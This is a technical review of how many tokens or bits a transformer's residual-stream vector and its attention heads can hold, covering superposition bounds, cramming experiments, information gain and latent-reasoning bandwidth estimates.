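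Garg and colleagues also show that the near-quadratic growth remains after adding a constant and a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their result requires the decoder to succeed for every combination of items. ReLU can help more when the standard is average error, as in an example from Shi and colleagues in which one dimension holds two items that are rarely present. If the items have opposite directions, the sign of the number shows which one is there, and two ReLU functions can separate them. As the items become rarer, the share of variance that the ReLU decoder leaves unexplained falls towards zero, while any linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained. The decoder can fail when both items are present, but these cases are too rare to add much to the average error.

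Some evidence suggests that more elaborate decoding works better on real residual streams. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, on one layer of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Each version could use up to 32 directions at a time. When Vompa replaced the layer's vectors with the reconstructions, a version that chose all its directions in one step raised the model's loss by 0.100, while one that found a direction, subtracted it, and then looked for the next raised it by 0.041. But another iterative method, which adjusted all the strengths together, did worse than the one-step version after 8 or 16 rounds. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very strong components in language-model vectors, which are best removed first. The experiment used simple children's stories, and the learned directions need not correspond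 to tokens. Vompa also calls the link between the theory and how language models work speculative.

### Bits per dimension

Dividing the information in a sum of token directions by the vector's width shows how efficiently the sum uses the vector. There are $\binom{|V|}{k}$ sets of *k* tokens, so identifying one takes $\log_2 \binom{|V|}{k}$ bits. This is less than 17 bits per token because a set has no order.

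| Limit at width 4,096 | Tokens | Bits in the set | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed for every combination | 5 | 78 | 0.02 |
| Typical combinations, cut-off at one half | 43 | 554 | 0.14 |
| Rough ceiling | 174 | 1,903 | 0.46 |

If each token has its own position, their order also carries information, and the ceiling rises to 174 × 17 bits, or 0.72 bits per dimension. The per-dimension figure equals 1/(2 ln 2) at any width. Vocabulary size cancels out because a larger vocabulary allows fewer tokens but more information per token.

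Decoders that remove interference can exceed 0.72 bits per dimension. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) studies hyperdimensional computing, which represents data structures as combinations of long random vectors. The paper adds a technique from telecommunications in which the decoder subtracts the items it has already identified and then decodes the rest again. This raised the best reported rate from 1.20 to 1.40 bits per dimension for small codebooks (the lists of possible items) and from 0.60 to 1.26 for larger ones. At a width of 4,096, a rate of 1.26 would give about 5,160 bits, or 304 Llama 3 tokens, if it also held for a vocabulary as large as Llama 3's.

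Better decoding could recover even more tokens, because the limit comes from the decoding method rather than the sum itself. *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* proves that sums of random vectors can carry information reliably at any rate up to the capacity of a noisy channel, if the receiver picks the best-fitting of all permitted combinations. That capacity is very high if the only noise is rounding error. But 43 positions with 128,256 possible tokens each allow more than 10²¹⁹ combinations, so comparing them all is infeasible.

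Even 1.4 bits is far below the roughly 10.5 bits of information in a typical bfloat16 coordinate. A vector could hold many more tokens if it stored their ID numbers directly in its bits. Vompa points out that in such compact formats, a small error can corrupt an ID number and return an unrelated token. When the vector is a sum of token directions, a small error changes every score only slightly. Sums also suit the transformer architecture, which combines vectors by addition and reads them with dot products.

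### Estimates for trained models

Trained embeddings are not random, so the figures above may not apply to them. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) tries to estimate from trained embeddings how many directions a model can use. For each of several dozen open models, Guha computed the overlaps between pairs of token embeddings and took their mean plus two standard deviations as the limit on overlap between unrelated items. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, this limit is 0.0645.

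Guha then asked how many directions fit in the space if no two may overlap by more than that amount. A formula fitted to random vectors gave 277, far fewer than the number of tokens. Guha concluded that training must pack directions much more tightly than chance does, and used an optimizer to spread out sets of up to 32,000 vectors by reducing their largest overlaps. A formula fitted to these sets gave about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

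The figure of 277 doesn't support that conclusion, because the threshold, two standard deviations above the mean, is a limit for most pairs, while the formula requires every pair to stay within it. If the overlaps followed a bell curve, about 2 per cent of pairs would exceed the threshold, or nearly 12 million in Llama 2 7B. The same calculation also fails for random vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the mean of their overlaps plus two standard deviations is 0.031, and for that value the formula allows only about four directions, no matter how many vectors are in the set. Llama 2's embeddings, with a threshold of 0.0645, are further from perpendicular than random vectors.

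The estimate of 40 million, which comes from a formula with four fitted constants, is also very sensitive to the choice of formula. Guha gives a simpler formula with one constant that fits the optimized sets almost as well but yields about 2.2 billion directions for the same model. Both extrapolate from measurements on at most 32,000 vectors to numbers more than a thousand times larger. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable because capacity depends exponentially on the square of the threshold, and recommends using them only to compare models. At a width of 8,192, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion.

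The number of available directions is also different from the number of items a vector can hold at once. Choosing one of 40 million directions conveys only about 25 bits.

The vectors in the optimized sets do overlap less than random ones. According to Guha's simpler formula, 32,000 vectors can fit into 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above about 0.026, compared with about 0.09 for random vectors. If the formula also held for 128,256 vectors, their largest overlap would be 0.033, and the number of tokens guaranteed for every combination would rise from 5 to 15. There is no sign that training arranges token embeddings this way, and little reason to expect it, because similar words are easier to process if they have similar vectors.

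The measured overlaps suggest that a vector can hold fewer tokens with real embeddings than with random ones. If the overlaps in Llama 2 had a mean of zero and its threshold of 0.0645 came entirely from their spread, their standard deviation would be 0.032, twice the random value. Interference would then be as strong as for random vectors in about 960 dimensions. For a vocabulary of 32,000, the limit with a cut-off at one half would fall from about 49 tokens to about 12. Elhage and colleagues report that token embeddings lie mostly within a small fraction of the available dimensions, which is consistent with this estimate.

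Guha found much larger departures from the random picture in one group of models, most of which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Their thresholds were above 0.2, and their average overlaps were typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Guha argues that such embeddings cannot serve as distinguishable directions, but a high average overlap may only mean that all the embeddings share a large common component, which a decoder can ignore. Garg and colleagues construct directions that are almost parallel but that linear probes can still read, because each probe is nearly perpendicular to the shared component. Linear decoding depends on how strongly one item's probe responds to another item's direction. The overlap between the two directions matters only if the decoder uses the directions themselves as probes.

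Overlaps between related tokens are harder to deal with. Guha found clusters of variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and some tokens are the nearest neighbour of ten or more others. If "cat" and "Cat" overlapped by 0.6, a vector that held only "cat" would give "Cat" a score of 0.6, and a decoder with a cut-off of 0.5 would report both. Probes that respond only to the difference between them could separate them, but that difference is a smaller signal, so noise and other stored tokens obscure it more easily. A vector is therefore likely to lose a word's exact spelling before its general meaning.

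## Capacity measured by compressing text into one vector

Kuratov and colleagues measured capacity by experiment, whereas the limits so far come from formulas about idealized vectors and decoders. They searched for a single vector that would make a trained language model reproduce a given text, and lengthened the text until the search failed. Later papers call this procedure cramming.

### The cramming experiment

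The experimenters keep a trained model's weights fixed and put one extra vector in front of the text, where the first token's embedding would normally go. The vector has the same width as a token embedding but doesn't have to match one, and its coordinates start at random values.

The model then predicts each token of the text from this vector and the tokens before it. An optimizer adjusts only the vector to raise the probability of the correct tokens. It runs for up to 5,000 steps and stops early if the model's top prediction is right at every position. With the larger models and longer texts, this takes 10 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

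Each text needs its own search for a vector, which makes the method impractical for compression. It is still useful for measuring capacity because it doesn't rely on an encoder network to produce the vector. Networks that compress text in a single pass can rarely fit more than ten tokens into a vector without losing some.

Kuratov and colleagues tested 50 texts at each of several lengths and recorded the greatest length at which the model predicted more than 99 per cent of tokens correctly. With passages from old books, Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.2-1B reached 512 and Pythia-160M reached 80. The next length tested after 1,568 was 2,048, so the true limit for Llama-3.1-8B may be somewhat higher. Fan fiction that appeared online after the models' release gave the same three figures, so memorization of the books during training is unlikely to explain the results.

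### Information gain

On texts made of words picked at random from a list of 100,000, Llama-3.1-8B recovered only 792 tokens from one vector, about half as many as for ordinary prose, even though the vector was the same size. The model can predict many tokens of ordinary prose without help, so the vector has to supply only the rest. The token count therefore depends on both the vector's capacity and how well the model predicts the text.

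Information gain separates the two. It is the model's total cross-entropy on the text without the vector, minus its total cross-entropy with it:

$$C_H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(t_i \mid m, t_{<i})$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position *i*, $t_{<i}$ the tokens before it, and *m* the trained vector. If the vector raises a token's probability from 1/1,024 to 1/2, the number of bits needed to encode it falls from 10 to 1, a gain of 9 bits. A token the model would have predicted with near certainty without the vector adds almost nothing.

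By this measure, the two kinds of text give similar results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gain was 4,866 bits on books and 4,541 bits on random words, a difference of 7 per cent. When a text was too long for the model to reproduce from the vector, the gain still stayed about the same, however long the text was. The vector's capacity is therefore limited in bits, and the number of tokens it can hold depends on how many bits each one needs.

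Extra vectors add capacity almost in proportion. With 16 of them, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as with one.

Information gain can still overstate what a vector stores, because it is measured against the model's own predictions, which may be poor. Suppose a model's predictions are suited to ordinary prose, so it uses 20 bits to encode each word of a random list, although 16.6 bits are enough to identify one word out of 100,000. A vector that conveyed only "this is a list of random words" could save up to 3.4 bits per word without identifying any of them. Over 300 words, that could add about 1,000 bits to the gain. A similar effect may explain why the Pythia models, unlike the Llama models, had gains 26 to 46 per cent higher on random words than on books.

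### Bits per dimension

The last two columns are calculated from the gains Kuratov and colleagues report on random words. Dividing the gain by the width of the vector gives the bits per dimension. Dividing it by 16 times the width gives the share of the storage bound at 16 bits per coordinate.

| Model | Width | Gain in bits | Bits per dimension | Share of storage bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 501 | 0.65 | 4.1% |
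| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 630 | 0.62 | 3.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 1,108 | 0.54 | 3.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 1,026 | 0.40 | 2.5% |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 1,852 | 0.90 | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 2,265 | 1.11 | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 3,383 | 1.10 | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4,541 | 1.11 | 6.9% |

The three Llama models hold similar amounts of information per dimension. Kuratov and colleagues concluded that the 8B model uses its vector better than the 3B model, but they list both at a width of 4,096. The 3B model's width is 3,072, as *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* reports. With that correction, the difference on random words disappears. On books, the 8B model still holds slightly more, at 1.19 bits per dimension against 1.07.

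The paper's own measure of utilization is also much higher than 7 per cent, at 28 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on books. It divides the number of extra tokens the model gets right by the maximum number that could fit in the vector. The result is higher because that maximum assumes 17 bits for every token, while the vector supplied only about 4.4 bits for each extra token in the books.

A rate of 1.1 bits per dimension is about a tenth of the 10.5 bits that a typical bfloat16 coordinate can hold. It is above the 0.72 bits at which simple linear decoding of summed random directions fails, and slightly below the 1.26 bits that Kleyko and colleagues achieved with a decoder that subtracts what it has already identified. Llama comes surprisingly close to this purpose-built method, given that nobody trained it to decode such vectors.

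Part of the unused capacity comes from duplication. When Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same text from different starting points, the results were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Points on the straight line between two such vectors didn't reproduce the text without errors, so the set of solutions isn't convex. If *N* vectors produce the same text, the choice among them wastes log₂ *N* bits. If duplication were the only loss, about 2^61,000 of the 2^65,536 possible bit patterns would produce each text. Most of these patterns would differ only in digits too small to affect the output.

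### Counting the prompts a model can tell apart

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, explain why cramming must fail beyond some length. They assume that every input vector lies within a distance *r* of the origin, and that the model can't tell two inputs apart if they differ by less than a precision ε. With *m* input vectors of width *d*, the number of different sequences the model can generate is then at most

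$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

The proof counts distinguishable prompts. If the model always picks its top prediction, each prompt leads to exactly one output, so there can't be more outputs than distinguishable prompts. A prompt of *m* vectors is a point in a space of *dm* dimensions. Distinguishable prompts are at least ε apart, so balls of radius ε/2 centered on them don't overlap, and all of these balls fit inside one of radius *r* + ε/2. As in the derivation of Shannon's formula, the number of small balls is at most the large ball's volume divided by the volume of a small one. That ratio is (*r* + ε/2)/(ε/2) raised to the power *dm*, which is the formula above.

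Some of the |V|^*n* sequences of *n* tokens must therefore be out of reach when

$$n > \frac{d\,\log_2(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\log_2|V|}\,m$$

and beyond this length, each additional token divides the largest possible share of reachable sequences by |V|. The formula has the same form as the storage bound, with log₂(1 + 2*r*/ε) in place of the bits per coordinate. If a model could distinguish 1,024 values in each coordinate, the limit for one Llama-3.1-8B vector would be 10 × 4,096/16.97, or about 2,414 tokens.

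To test this, Meyer and colleagues repeated the cramming experiment with one to five vectors. They counted a success only if the model then generated the whole text by itself without error. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then fell sharply. That length grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, by about 137 tokens per vector for Pythia-1B, according to their slides.

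Across seven models, the simplest theoretical limit was 7.8 to 20.4 times the measured one. A refined version accounts for a model's vectors filling an elongated region instead of a ball, and for common tokens taking up more of that region than rare ones. This lowered the ratio to between 4.6 and 10.8. The paper's abstract gives a ratio below 10, but Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B slightly exceed that even in the refined version.

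These factors probably make the bound look tighter than it is, because they are based on results for passages from books, whereas the bound counts arbitrary sequences of tokens. Meyer and colleagues found that random sequences reached their limit at shorter lengths, so the gap would be wider for them. Passages from books are also such a small share of all possible sequences that a model could in principle reproduce every one of them well beyond the length at which it can no longer reproduce most sequences.

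A second theorem in the same paper limits the output for prompts of any length, under a stronger assumption about precision. As evidence, Meyer and colleagues fine-tuned models to copy random strings of up to 50 symbols and found that accuracy collapsed on longer ones. But the theorem's limit grows exponentially with width and would exceed 10²⁰⁰ tokens even at a width of 768, so failures at ordinary lengths can't test it. The models more likely failed because the training strings were short.

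### Reproducing the text without help

The figure of 1,568 tokens depends on how Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy. They used teacher forcing, a standard training method that gives the model the correct preceding tokens at each position, even if it predicted some of them wrongly. A model that generates text has to continue from its own output. An accuracy of 99 per cent allows about 16 errors in 1,568 tokens, and in generated text one early error can make everything after it wrong.

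*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that this often happens. In one set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 99.1 per cent with the correct prefix supplied and 0.4 per cent when the model generated the text alone. Almost all the generated texts had an error in one of the first two tokens. In other runs, with 1,568 tokens, the two accuracies were 99.96 and 40 per cent. The latter had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which suggests that the model reproduced some texts almost completely and others hardly at all.

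Their alternative trains the vector on the first token alone until the model generates it correctly, then adds the second token and continues from the same vector, and so on. The procedure ends when the optimizer can't fit another token within a fixed number of steps. The model can generate the text up to that point exactly. On Llama-3.1-8B, this text averaged 1,438 tokens, with a standard deviation of 380, and the information gain was 4,391 bits. That is still 1.07 bits per dimension, so the stricter test lowers the capacity estimate only slightly.

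The way the optimizer searches makes a larger difference. Tarasov and colleagues also tried writing the vector as a combination of a few hundred or fewer trainable directions, which they adjusted along with the amounts of each. The final vector had the same width as before and went into the same frozen model, but it often held much more:

| Model | Exact tokens, direct search | Exact tokens, restricted search | Gain, direct search | Gain, restricted search |
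|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 1,697 | 4,391 bits | 4,814 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 430 | 500 | 1,639 bits | 1,874 bits |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 957 | 1,208 bits | 3,271 bits |
| Gemma-3-4B | 214 | 697 | 783 bits | 2,141 bits |

All these results are lower limits on what a vector can make the model produce, because a better search might find a better vector. SmolLM2-1.7B has a width of 2,048, so its 3,271 bits come to 1.6 bits per dimension, well above the 1.1 for the Llama models.

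The same caution applies to the Pythia results. With Pythia-1.4B, Kuratov and colleagues reached 160 tokens and 793 bits on books, while Tarasov and colleagues reached 430 tokens and 1,639 bits by direct search on the same collection of books. Kuratov and colleagues suggested that low utilization might indicate insufficient training, but at least half of the shortfall came from their search.

### Damage to other abilities

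A vector that makes a model reproduce a passage isn't necessarily a good summary of it. Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors for the opening texts of two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, and then gave the model both the vector and the original text. Although the vector should have been redundant, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62 to 41 per cent on HellaSwag and from 64 to 43 per cent on ARC-Easy, even when the vector reproduced the text perfectly. Guessing gives 25 per cent on both tests.

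Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in which the model had to write its answers, fell to almost zero because the model no longer produced valid answers. A random vector in the same place did little harm, so the damage came from how the vector was trained and not just from its being an unfamiliar input.

To find the cause, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in some layers and not in others. Blocking it in the first few layers restored accuracy on HellaSwag but left the model unable to reproduce the text. Later layers attended to the vector much more, but blocking attention to it in any one of them changed little. The model therefore extracts the stored text in its early layers, and the same layers' attention to the vector interferes with normal processing of the prompt.

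Tarasov and colleagues conclude that cramming shows how easily a vector can steer a model, not that the vector holds a dense representation of meaning. The number of bits is the same under either description, because making a model produce any one of 2^4,000 texts takes at least 2^4,000 distinguishable vectors. But their results do show that the model can't use those bits for much besides reciting the text.

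### The vector and its decoder

The capacity that cramming measures for a vector depends on the model that reads it, and it differs considerably between models of equal width. On random words, Kuratov and colleagues found gains ranging from 1,068 bits for OPT-1.3B to 2,265 bits for Llama-3.2-1B, both with a width of 2,048. They warn against comparing gains between models with different vocabularies. Differences in how well the search worked may also explain part of this range.

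Tarasov and colleagues tested the effect of the decoder more directly by removing layers. They kept only the first few layers of a model, retrained it briefly to repair the cut, and measured how many tokens it could reproduce exactly. The width of the input vector didn't change:

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | not tested | 1,438 |
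| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |

The full Llama model retrieves 1,438 tokens of a book from one vector of 4,096 coordinates, so the vector can evidently hold that many, and the lower counts in the first row are due to the decoder. Some of the difference may come from knowledge of language, because a deeper model can guess more tokens without the vector. The paper gives only token counts for this experiment, not information gain, which would have separated retrieval from guessing.

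SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced fewer tokens with all 24 layers than with four, although Tarasov and colleagues say the increase with depth holds in every family. The restricted search later reproduced 957 tokens with the full model, so the direct search had probably failed to find good vectors for it.

Adding layers, changing the model and improving the search all raised the measured capacity without widening the vector. The 7 per cent of the storage bound that Llama reaches therefore depends on the decoder and the search method as well as the vector. It is a lower limit on what the vector can store, and we can infer little from it about how much more the vector could store.

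The experiment also differs from how layers normally read the residual stream. The trained vector enters at the bottom of the network, so every layer can process it, and the model uses it again for each new token. A gain of 4,866 bits over 1,568 tokens is only about 3 bits per token. Ordinarily, a layer halfway up the network has to work in a single pass with whatever the stream contains at that point, and that content won't have been arranged to suit that layer.

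### Natural hidden states

Hidden states, the residual-stream vectors that a model computes from real text, seem to hold far less information than crammed vectors. The entropy estimates for Llama-3.2-1B in *Binary Autoencoder* were all below 700 bits, or 0.34 bits per dimension, at positions up to the 1,024th token. Crammed vectors for the same model reached 2,265 bits.

A hidden state can't have more entropy than the text so far, because it depends only on that text. Low entropy early in a text therefore doesn't show that capacity is low. But at about 3 bits per token, 1,024 tokens contain some 3,000 bits, and the estimates had levelled off far below that. If the estimates are right, a hidden state late in a text keeps less than a quarter of the information in the preceding text.

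It is hard to tell whether these estimates are right. The method adds up the entropies of the digits in its binary codes, which overestimates the total if the digits depend on each other, and training discourages dependence only between pairs of digits. Converting the vectors to binary also discards information, which lowers the estimate. In a compression test, vectors rebuilt from these codes had an overlap of only 0.68 to 0.86 with the originals. In the paper's check on artificial vectors of known entropy, the method did well, but those vectors were sums of independently chosen parts, for which adding up separate entropies is correct.

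Natural hidden states also don't need to use their full capacity, because later positions can look back at earlier ones through attention and no single vector has to hold the whole text. How much a vector needs to hold depends on the task. When the model classified film reviews, the estimated entropy of its last hidden state fell as the prompt included more worked examples, even though the prompt became longer. The paper interprets this as the removal of information that the task doesn't need. If so, a plateau below 700 bits may reflect how much information the model needs rather than a fixed bandwidth.

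### Passing hidden states instead of tokens

Quanta Magazine (2025) describes Coconut, a latent-reasoning model based on a modified GPT-2 that feeds its final hidden state back to the input without turning it into a token. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) expect future systems to reason this way. The post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes their estimate of the benefit, "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information". Another post, *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, cites the passage as a figure for the total information lost when a model has to pass information through text.

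The estimated factor of 1,000 compares storage, as does the 2,700-fold gap in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits to store, about as much as one 16-bit coordinate. A vector with more than 1,038 of these coordinates therefore takes over 1,000 times as much storage as a token. The ratio would be about 3,950 for Llama-3.1-8B and 787 for GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768 and a smaller vocabulary.

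The measurements give much smaller factors. For a vector of Llama-3.2-1B, the only model with all three figures:

| Measure | Bits | Equivalent in 17-bit tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bound | 32,768 | 1,931 |
| Cramming, random words | 2,265 | 133 |
| Estimate for natural hidden states | under 700 | at most 41 |

The word "potentially" therefore matters in the original claim. A factor of over 1,000 is correct for what the vector could store, but the best vectors found so far for this model delivered about 130 tokens' worth, and those the model produces itself probably hold less. None of these numbers is an upper limit for a system designed to pass vectors, because such a system would train the part that writes the vector and the part that reads it together, whereas cramming keeps the decoder frozen.

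If we counted each token as the 2 to 4 bits that a token conveys on average in context, all the factors would be several times higher. But a hidden state is also predictable from context, because the text so far and the model's weights fully determine it. A reader who had both and unlimited time to compute would learn nothing new from it.

The practical benefit of passing on the hidden state is saved computation. In an ordinary transformer, the next step can already use more than the last token, because each layer's attention can read the vectors that earlier positions had on entering that layer. But it can't read what later layers computed from those vectors. Those results reach the early layers of the next step only through the chosen token, and the 1,000-fold figure applies only to this route. Feeding the hidden state back would let the next step start from those results instead of recomputing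 them in a fixed number of layers.

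## What an attention head passes on about a token

Only attention can carry a token's identity from its own position to another, and each head's channel is much narrower than the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head has 128 dimensions and the stream has 4,096. A head can lose the token's identity when it projects the source vector down to its own width, averages vectors from several positions, or adds its output to a stream that already holds other content.

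### The value-output map

A head adds the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} W_O W_V N(h_j)$ to the stream. The matrix $W_V$ turns the 4,096 coordinates at each position into 128 numbers, the value vector. $W_O$ turns the weighted average of the value vectors back into 4,096 coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues treat a head as two separate parts. The attention weights determine which positions the head reads, and the value-output map $W_O W_V$ determines what information it takes from each one and how it writes that information. If two later positions give an earlier token the same weight, they receive the same contribution from it.

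The value-output map has 4,096 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 128 because it first reduces each source vector to 128 numbers. A source vector can therefore change in at least 3,968 independent directions without affecting the map's output.

A head with a low-rank value map can still give each token a different value vector. Two tokens get the same value vector only if the difference between their source vectors lies in the directions that the head discards. Because a vocabulary is finite, a random projection almost never sends two tokens to exactly the same point. The head in the toy model merged tokens because its hand-picked map from (*x*, *y*) to (0, 2*x*) discards *y*. A map to (0, 2*x* + *y*) also has rank 1, but it would give the four tokens different second coordinates: 3, 1, −1 and −3. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about models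 such as Llama 3. Their value projections have no inverse for arbitrary vectors, but an attacker can still identify a token by running candidates from the vocabulary through the model and comparing the results.

### Copying one token and averaging ten

Different value vectors are of little use if a small error can turn one into another. Suppose that the value vectors of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens have length 1 and point in random directions in the head's 128 dimensions. By the same formula as for the full stream, the largest overlap between one token and any other is

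$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 128{,}256}{128}} \approx 0.43$$

compared with 0.076 at a width of 4,096. If the head puts all its weight on one position, the correct token scores 1 and no other scores much above 0.43. Even the closest pair in the whole vocabulary would overlap by only about 0.61. One token copied alone therefore stays identifiable, with room for some error.

If the head averages ten different tokens equally, each one scores about 0.10. The overlaps have random signs, so their combined interference grows with the square root of their number, and its largest value over the vocabulary is 0.1 × √10 × 0.43, or 0.136. About 20 absent tokens would outscore a typical token that is present, so simple matching fails. The limit for simple matching is roughly five tokens, where the signal equals the largest interference.

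Averaging fails here because the width is so small. Dividing by ten does no harm in itself, since it shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest interference from the same ten tokens would be 0.024, far below the signal of 0.10.

Identifying a set of ten tokens takes 148 bits, and the 128 numbers can store 2,048 bits at 16 bits each. A better decoder might therefore recover the set, but it would need to extract 1.16 bits per dimension, which is close to the 1.26 that Kleyko and colleagues reached by subtracting each item after identifying it.

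### Sharp attention

Attention weights are rarely equal. A token's score is roughly its weight, while the largest interference is 0.43 times the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. With ten positions, a moderate preference for one token is enough to make it readable:

| Weight on the main token | Weight on each of the other nine | Largest interference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.43 |
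| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

When attention is sharp enough to give the main token a weight of 0.5, that token scores more than twice the largest interference. The other nine tokens score about 0.056 each, well below the largest interference, so simple matching can't recover them.

Attention weights can be misleading about how much each token contributes to a head's output if value vectors differ in length. Elhage and colleagues found that when no token matches a head's pattern, the head often attends to a default position, such as the start of the text, where the value vector is small. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on a default position whose value vector has a length of 0.05, that position contributes a vector of length 0.04. A token with the remaining 0.2 of the weight and a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.2, which is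 five times as long.

### Several heads

More heads can make up for the small width of each. Suppose four heads with separate random value projections average the same ten tokens with equal weights. Their outputs together contain 512 numbers, so the largest interference falls to 0.068 and a decoder that reads all four outputs can identify the tokens. The heads can also split the tokens between them, each attending sharply to a different position.

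In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 attention heads in each layer share eight value projections. Each projection outputs 128 numbers per position, so a layer's attention can take at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers from any one position. Heads that share a projection can still weight the positions differently, so later layers can receive several different weighted averages of the same value vectors.

Heads also seem to overlap in where they write. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of attention outputs and the residual stream in several models, using 10 million vectors of each type. Effective rank is a count of dimensions that is lower when the variation is concentrated in a few of them. It was around 60 per cent of the width for attention outputs, summed over all heads in a layer, and around 90 per cent for the residual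 stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 39 per cent of the attention output's dimensions recovered over 99 per cent of the performance lost when that output is removed. Wang and colleagues trace much of the effect to the output matrix and suggest that the heads' subspaces overlap. If so, adding heads reduces interference by less than the calculation with separate random projections implies.

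There is some evidence that models spread information over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, which presents its results as preliminary, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for single attention layers of an 18-layer model. Each of the replacement's 100,000 learned features could move between positions through any combination of heads. When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also found that features ranged from those that move a single dimension to those that copy large chunks of a vector, with no clear division between the two. A head's width is therefore only an upper limit on what a given behaviour transfers, and a behaviour that uses few dimensions may move a word's gender or tense without its identity.

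### Real value vectors

Trained value vectors aren't random. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) measured the stable rank of the value vectors in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found it low in every layer. Stable rank is the total squared size of a set of vectors divided by the part along their strongest direction. If the value vectors effectively filled only 32 of a head's 128 dimensions, the largest overlap would rise from 0.43 to 0.86. A single token could still be identified, but two tokens averaged equally could not.

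Stable rank may exaggerate the problem, because one strong direction is enough to lower it. If one of 128 directions has ten times the power of each of the others, the stable rank is (10 + 127)/10, or about 14, even though the other 127 directions are still available.

A random projection to 128 dimensions roughly preserves the overlap between the embeddings of related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat", but adds more error to each score. A trained projection can separate such tokens better than a random one by keeping the directions in which they differ, or worse if the head's task doesn't depend on the difference.

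### Adding the output to the stream

Suppose the stream at the destination already holds content of length 1, spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, and the head adds one copied token with length *s*. If $W_O$ preserves angles, the largest interference combines 0.43*s* from the other tokens' overlaps with 0.076 from the existing content:

$$\sqrt{(0.43s)^2 + 0.076^2}$$

The copied token scores highest once *s* exceeds about 0.084. A token written with the full width of the stream would need a length of 0.076, so the narrow projection only slightly increases the length needed for a single sharp copy. When the head averages ten tokens, a longer output doesn't help, because the interference from the other tokens grows along with the signal.

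Existing content interferes more with the copy if both lie in the same directions. If a head copied the embedding of "New" unchanged to the position of "York", the stream there would hold the sum of the two embeddings, and later layers could not determine which word was the current one. To avoid this, the value-output map has to write copied tokens in different directions from those the embedding table uses.

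### Previous-token heads

A previous-token head attends mostly to the position just before the current one, so at "York" in "New York" it fetches "New". Its usual purpose requires the token's identity, not just its general meaning. In a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, Elhage and colleagues found that the output of one such head in the first layer supports induction heads in the second, which continue sequences that have occurred before. If the current token is "D" and the text earlier contained "Dursley", an induction head attends to the position whose *previous* token was "D" and raises the probability of the token there. It can find that position only because the previous-token head copied "D" into it.

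The mechanism also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens. Knowing which words usually go together can't help there, so the copies must distinguish arbitrary tokens. But the induction head only has to tell a copy apart from the other copies in the same text. For 100 tokens at width 128, the largest overlap with a given one would be about 0.27, compared with 0.43 for the full vocabulary. Success at this task therefore doesn't prove that a copy could be picked out from the whole vocabulary.

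The value-output map adds no record of where a token came from. In a rotary model, position affects the attention weights but not the value vectors, so in the first layer a token has the same value vector at every position. Later layers can infer the token's position from which head wrote it, because whatever appears in a previous-token head's output directions is probably the previous token. This has the same effect as giving each position its own set of directions.

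A head that attends less selectively provides weaker information about order. The previous-token head that Elhage and colleagues describe also attended somewhat to the current token and to the one two places back. With weights of, say, 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the largest interference in a head of width 128 would be about 0.29, so only the previous token would be readable. If the weights were equal, all three tokens might be readable, but the output would not show their order. In deeper layers, a head can also copy positional information that earlier layers have written into the source vectors.

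### Recovering masked tokens from later positions

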